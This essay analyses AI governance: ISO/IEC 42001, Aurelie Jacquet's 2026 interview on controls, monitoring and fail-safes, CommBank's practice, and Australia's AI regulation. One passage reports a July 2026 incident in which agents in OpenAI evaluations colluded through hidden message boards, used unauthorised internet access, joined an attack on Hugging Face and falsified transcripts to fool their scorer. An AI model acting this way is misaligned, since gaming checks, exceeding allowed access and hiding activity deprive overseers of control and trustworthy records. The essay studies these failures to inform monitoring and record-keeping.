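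Just Security gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of the harm that can follow. The tax authority used an algorithm to flag claims for possible fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately affecting parents from immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review. The authority could have ignored such a standard, but critics could have cited it to press for an earlier correction.

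The essay proposes testing any AI rule or standard by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. ISO/IEC 42001 only partly passes, because an auditor can object to a missing impact assessment but not to a high error limit that the company chose.

Countries with different ideas of fairness can all adopt ISO/IEC 42001 partly because it does not require them to agree on what is fair. This complicates Jacquet's argument for interoperability. A stricter standard would give companies and courts more guidance, but fewer governments could accept it without changing their laws. In Kyoto, Jacquet answered that standards should leave room for diverse views. That makes sense if each country then sets its own rules on fairness, but where a legislature does not, companies decide what is fair.

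Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses of AI, which is close to what Casovan wanted in Kyoto. American employment law has a precedent. In 1978, federal agencies issued guidelines on how to compare pass rates between groups in hiring tests and what size of gap signals a problem. Just Security notes that the guidelines do not fit AI hiring tools well, because the agencies wrote them for pencil-and-paper tests. Still, they show that public bodies can turn a general ban on discrimination into something an employer can measure.

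### The AI companies' own standards body

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body with a much narrower membership than SC 42. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted a federal role, but a draft White House order did not get enough support within the administration.

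The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected industry to provide most of the money. He argued that large-scale testing requires top technical staff and a great deal of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). SC 42 has no comparable testing operation, and its volunteers could hardly run one. A body funded by the largest developers might therefore learn far more about a new model than an auditor who checks a company's procedures.

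It would also give the companies being tested a large part in setting the tests. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and said the dispute was over who writes the rules. Cohere competes with those labs and has its own interest in the answer. But SC 42's voting rule addresses its complaint, at least on paper, because Canada's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

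The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Jacquet's case for early agreement on good practice also came from finance. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies, however, had not said what their body could do to a member that broke its rules.

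## The 2026 podcast interview: from AI policies to working controls

Jacquet's panels and statements dealt mostly with how countries can share a standard. Her most detailed interview, *Scaling AI Responsibly* (Hammond-Errey, 2026), covers what a company has to do once it has a standard. The interview lasted about 75 minutes and was released on 24 March 2026. The transcript from Technology and Security is rough (it gives ISO/IEC 42001 as "402001"), but most of her argument is clear.

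Jacquet ended with her main point, that an AI policy is only a first step. Scaling AI with a policy but no working controls, she said, means "scaling your risk" too. For example, a bank might promise in its policy to treat loan applicants fairly. To put that into practice, it could compare refusal rates between groups of applicants every month and name a manager who has to act if the gap passes a set limit.

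### Choosing what to use AI for

Jacquet's procedure starts with one specific use of AI. The team checks whether it can meet the legal requirements for the product, whether suitable data exists or the company can get it, and whether people need the result and can fit it into their work. She said hospitals had received one badly designed system after another, and staff had not adopted them.

She was most positive about using AI to detect fraud, run supply chains and monitor railways, where the data is good and the process is clear. She was least positive about emotion recognition, because people express emotions so differently. She said many countries had more or less banned it for that reason, but the best-known ban, in the EU's AI Act, covers only workplaces and education.

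She also said that three quarters of AI incidents happen because people did not understand the requirements of their product or service. She gave no source, and the figure would be hard to check because it depends on how investigators classify the cause of each incident. If a chatbot quotes the wrong refund terms, for example, one investigator might blame a developer who did not know consumer law, while another might blame the model for inventing an answer or a manager for skipping the tests.

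She said she had worked on both of the documents she gave as examples of good practice. One is AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for teams that build AI systems. AWS's *Use case* describes a step in which the team writes down the problem, the system's inputs and outputs, and whether the AI is traditional, generative or agentic (able to act by itself). A team with several related uses should consider going through the guide separately for each.

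The other is *Our Approach to Adopting AI*, a report on the Commonwealth Bank's use of AI. The bank writes that it collaborated with the chair of Australia's AI standards committee, but does not name her. When it released the report in February, CommBank (2026) called it the first of its kind from an Australian bank.

Both documents leave out general-purpose assistants, a very common use of generative AI. AWS warns that its guide does not suit a system meant "to chat with anyone about anything". CommBank announced in 2025 that it would roll out ChatGPT Enterprise to its staff, but its report does not cover employees' own use of AI or the assistants they create for internal work. An employee may ask the same assistant to summarise a contract and then to draft a letter to a customer. Nobody chose either use in advance, so Jacquet's first step is hard to apply. A company can still limit what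 data the assistant can access and ban some uses, but those controls are much coarser.

### Controls at the Commonwealth Bank

CommBank's process illustrates what Jacquet means by controls better than her own remarks do. A team proposing an AI system first answers screening questions, and a system that needs closer oversight goes to specialists and senior leaders before development starts. Developers then document the model, check whether outcomes or error rates differ between customer groups, and test its accuracy. A colleague who did not build the model reviews it, and an authorised person must approve it before release.

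One control applies to the bank's chatbot, Ceba, which can use generative AI to answer some questions with information from the bank's public website. Software finds the relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Before the customer sees the answer, a further check compares it with those passages and flags anything they do not support. This should catch an invented fee, but it would not catch a wrong fee copied correctly from an outdated page.

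The bank's work on abusive payments fits Jacquet's advice to begin with a problem the company already knows. In 2019 CommBank found in a three-month sample that more than 8,000 customers had received repeated transfers of under a dollar with abusive messages attached. It first used a filter for abusive words, which missed subtler abuse, and then built an AI model. The model now identifies more than 3,600 cases a year. A specialist team reviews them before sending a warning letter or restricting the sender's digital banking.

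Most of CommBank's performance figures concern benefits, such as lower fraud losses and faster answers for staff. The bank gives no count of models that failed a review or that it had to switch off. Jacquet said a company cannot publish everything about its controls without creating a security problem. That is reasonable for the details of a fraud model, but a yearly count of failed reviews would help criminals very little and would show outsiders whether the reviews ever stop anything.

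She wanted boards to take part too. She said directors need to understand the basics and question managers as a litigator would, and she suggested that one director follow AI closely on behalf of the others. She also warned that a board could expose its lawyers' advice by using an AI note-taker to transcribe a meeting, because some American court cases suggested that legal advice loses its confidential status once someone feeds it into an AI system.

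### Monitoring and fail-safes

If a company does only one thing, Jacquet said, it should "monitor, monitor, monitor". The older reason to monitor is that a model's performance drops as conditions move away from its training data, and the company needs to know when to retrain it. Suppliers of generative models also retrain them regularly, so the company has to check after each update that the product still works as it should.

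She also pointed out that automation produces incidents at scale. If a chatbot answers 20,000 questions a day and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, it gives 100 wrong answers a day. If an update raises the error rate to 2 per cent, it gives 400. Staff who check 500 answers a day would then find about ten errors instead of two or three, and could react within a day or two. If they review the chatbot only once every 90 days, it could give 27,000 extra wrong answers before anyone notices. CommBank writes in its general description that its live models undergo "periodic" monitoring, but does not specify there how often.

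Trading firms had a "red button" for stopping an algorithm. Jacquet prefers the term fail-safe, because the company also needs a safer replacement for the algorithm. If a bank just switches off its fraud model, customers lose their protection. Going back to simpler rules would probably block more honest payments, but it would still stop some fraud. She treats a fail-safe as essential, whereas CommBank writes only that a model's safety measures "may include" shutdown or a fall-back.

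### What trading algorithms can teach about AI agents

Jacquet's most distinctive argument comes from her years supervising algorithmic traders. When one trading algorithm places an order, another responds by moving the price, and the first then responds to the new price. But every trade leaves a digital record, so an investigator can see who pushed the price. Rules govern what traders may do, and a firm that cannot justify its algorithm's trade can expect questions from the regulator.

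She expects AI agents to push one another in the same way, for instance by driving up the price of tennis shoes. But outside markets, "none of this is visible in real life".

Two imaginary shops show how this could happen. Shop A has better reviews, so its program charges 10 per cent more than shop B. Shop B wants to be slightly cheaper, so its program charges 2 per cent less than shop A. Shop B starts at $100, and A reprices first in each round.

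| Round | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110.00 | $107.80 |
| 2 | $118.58 | $116.21 |
| 5 | $148.55 | $145.58 |
| 10 | $216.25 | $211.93 |
| 20 | $458.30 | $449.13 |

Each round multiplies both prices by 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078, so they double in a little over nine rounds. In general, if A multiplies B's price by *a* and B multiplies A's price by *b*, prices climb whenever *ab* is greater than 1. If B undercut by 10 per cent instead, *ab* would be 0.99 and prices would slowly fall. Neither rule looks dangerous, and testing either program against a rival with a fixed price would not reveal the problem. A simple control, such as a $180 ceiling in shop A's program, would stop the climb in the eighth round.

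Shop A's records show that B kept raising its price, but not why. The customer sees only that the shoes are expensive. On a stock exchange, an investigator could compare both sides' orders and find the loop in minutes.

Jacquet expects pressure for registers of AI systems and for records of how those systems interact, so that companies can justify what their agents did. The records matter more, because a register could show that two online shops use pricing software, but an investigator would still need time-stamped logs from both and the legal power to combine them. Her remedy is much harder to apply outside finance because online shops have no equivalent of an exchange, which stands between traders and keeps a common record.

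She was also enthusiastic about using digital twins, which are software copies of real processes, to test safely how systems interact. A twin containing both pricing programs would reveal the loop before it affected any customers. But Shop A doesn't have Shop B's program, so it would have to guess how that program behaves.

### Small adaptations and the Hugging Face incident

Jacquet argued that moving from older AI to generative AI, and then to agents, takes "a small adaptation" each time. This was sensible advice for companies that were waiting for the technology or the law to settle. A bank that already monitors its loan model has staff, procedures and records it can reuse for a chatbot.

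An incident four months later, in July 2026, was a much harder test of the idea. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

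Some of this supports Jacquet. Agents took up goals from other agents, much as her trading algorithms responded to each other's prices. Her emphasis on monitoring also looks right, because a fail-safe is of little use until someone knows there is a reason to use it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know that the board existed. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. Agents soon set up another board. OpenAI had been able to stop the runs all along, but began doing so only on 19 July, after a security alert.

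The incident is harder to reconcile with her confidence in records. METR found that agents had researched how to alter the transcripts of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. A trading algorithm does not normally rewrite the exchange's log, but with capable agents, a company has to keep its records where the agents cannot change them and check those records against other evidence.

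This was a research model with reduced safeguards in a hacking test, which is very different from a bank's chatbot. "Small adaptation" is still a fair description for a chatbot that answers questions from a website, but a poor one for agents that work for days and can use other computer systems. OpenAI's response included stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning. Few companies that buy AI could do all of that themselves.

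### Trust, insurance and transparency

Jacquet said no one can guarantee that people will trust an AI system, because everyone trusts differently. A company can only give people good grounds to trust it, which she called "justified trust". She sees certification as a way to provide those grounds, although a customer who wants to know how often a model is wrong also needs test results.

Insurance could give companies another reason to improve their controls. She said insurers had mostly not offered specific cover for AI, but some were looking at which frameworks help to manage its risks. If they began to sell such cover, companies with good practices might find it easier to get. This would also help to test her case for standards. An insurer that gave discounts to certified companies would lose money if they made as many claims as other companies, so it would have reason to compare the two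 groups. But its data would mainly cover losses that someone could claim for, and might miss cases such as a creditworthy migrant who never learns why a bank refused them a loan.

Jacquet rejected a single transparency rule for every use. Traders would never hand over their underlying models, she said, and an exchange that once tried to obtain them failed. Regulators can instead use registers and model cards, which are short documents on what a model can and cannot do, along with information from companies on how they use the model. For customers, she would rather explain the benefits and possible harms in a way that suits the product than rely on long privacy notices, which she thinks help neither customers nor companies.

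Australian law is moving towards the format she dislikes. Neely (2026) reports in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The duty applies when a program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone, even if a person reviews the output. A refused borrower who reads the policy will learn that software was involved, but not which part of the application counted against them.

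### Nudging and human oversight

When Hammond-Errey asked which AI risks governments underestimate, Jacquet named nudging and oversight together. Nudging steers people's choices through wording or presentation, often without their noticing. She recalled ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users trusted its psychological advice far too much, and said she may have been wrong to think AI would not change society so much. People persuade one another with words, and anyone can now produce persuasive ones.

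Her examples were more ordinary. A charity's website tracks who gives generously and shows those donors higher amounts without telling them why. A lender can show one screen instead of five to loan applicants who dislike clicking through them, which is convenient but removes a moment when they might have reconsidered.

The same influence can affect the people who are meant to supervise AI. Suppose an employee has to review 200 recommendations a day, with two and a quarter minutes for each, and ten of them are wrong. An employee who approves everything will be right 95 per cent of the time. A manager who looks only at that figure cannot tell this employee from a careful one. The company could test the employee by adding some cases with known errors and counting how many the employee catches.

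In Jacquet's subtler legal example, an AI system predicts a 1 per cent chance of success for every client with a certain kind of case, so nobody brings one. The courts then never get the chance to change the law, and the prediction appears to be correct. A reviewer would find the prediction very hard to challenge because it prevents the evidence against it from arising.

Jacquet wanted employees to have time to think and to question the system's output, and said companies should choose carefully where to put human oversight. International work on measuring the reliability of the system, the person and their interaction was only beginning, and she admitted she had no perfect answer. Giving employees more time is also expensive, because doubling the time for each review means hiring another reviewer or giving up much of the saving from automation.

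### Frontier AI and artificial general intelligence

Jacquet expected frontier models to receive much more attention in 2026. She saw a conflict between the researchers who study their safety and the people who manage AI risks in ordinary companies. Researchers work on preventing models from producing child sexual abuse material, for example, but a risk manager needs to know what the research means for the product the company is about to release. She hoped the two groups would cooperate and said this was starting to happen in some international forums.

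Her examples show how wide the gap is. AWS's guide doesn't cover the design of general-purpose models. CommBank has partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and processes for assessing outside suppliers, but a bank can hardly repeat a frontier developer's safety research. It has to rely on what the developer discloses and then test the model in the bank's own setting.

Jacquet was sceptical of laws that define frontier models by a number, because she thought the technology would outgrow it. She also said she was "not a believer in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, disagrees. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

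Jacquet gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thinks such a system is impossible, far away or badly defined. The disagreement matters because her procedure depends on each use being narrow enough for a team to list its legal requirements and data. If Legg is right, companies may soon have systems that can do most kinds of office work, and reviewing each use before it starts would become very hard.

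### Adaptable law and Australia's mandatory standards

Jacquet thinks detailed, prescriptive laws suit AI badly because they are so hard to change. She thinks principles alone are not enough either, since companies struggled to work out what privacy principles required of them. She prefers a law that sets the direction, with standards and guidance that experts can update. Financial regulators worked this way as trading technology matured. She also criticised the EU's AI Act for adding general AI rules to sectors that already had their own.

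Four months later, Australia's government took what looks like the opposite course. Prime Minister Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" in his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) treats the speech as a significant shift. Albanese also created an Office of AI in his department that day. Its job includes designing the standards and putting them into law, according to PM&C's *Office of AI*. Jacquet's interview predates the speech, so her remarks are not about the plan.

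The two approaches conflict less than the word "mandatory" suggests, because none of the measures described here covers how a bank should manage a loan model. The media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, concentrates on large data centres, AI training and copyright. Developers of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. Artists would control whether companies train AI on their work. Neely puts the proposed threshold for data centres at 30 megawatts and adds that developers training frontier models would face safety conditions, including incident reporting.

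Prescriptive rules also make more sense for data centres than for chatbots. An inspector can measure a data centre's power and water use, but has to rely much more on judgement to decide whether a chatbot treats customers fairly. Albanese, too, wanted flexibility to keep pace with change, and said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk.

Both also worry that Australia will end up following rules written elsewhere. Jacquet's answer is to help write international standards. Albanese's is to use the country's land and energy as bargaining power to set terms at home, although he promised to consult trading partners and learn from other countries. Companies that build data centres in Australia will have to accept those terms, but a foreign company that only sells software there may never need one, so Jacquet's approach looks more promising for its products.

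The voluntary standards may still become part of the new system. Dundas Lawyers expect the mandatory rules to build on existing guidance and on international standards that Standards Australia has adopted. Parliament would then have to choose between citing a fixed edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and citing whichever edition is current, a choice Jacquet did not discuss. A law that cites a fixed edition will fall behind when SC 42 revises the text. Citing the current edition is more adaptable, but it would let a committee outside parliament change what Australian companies must do, and the unequal resources of national delegations would then affect Australian law.

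The government was also still adding to its plan in November. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that it had proposed a regulator for AI safety after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal. Jacquet had said that the hardest part of overseeing algorithmic trading was getting every regulator to understand it quickly, and that AI affects all of them. A specialist regulator could build up that knowledge in one place, but the bank's existing regulators would still need to understand AI well enough to judge a loan model.
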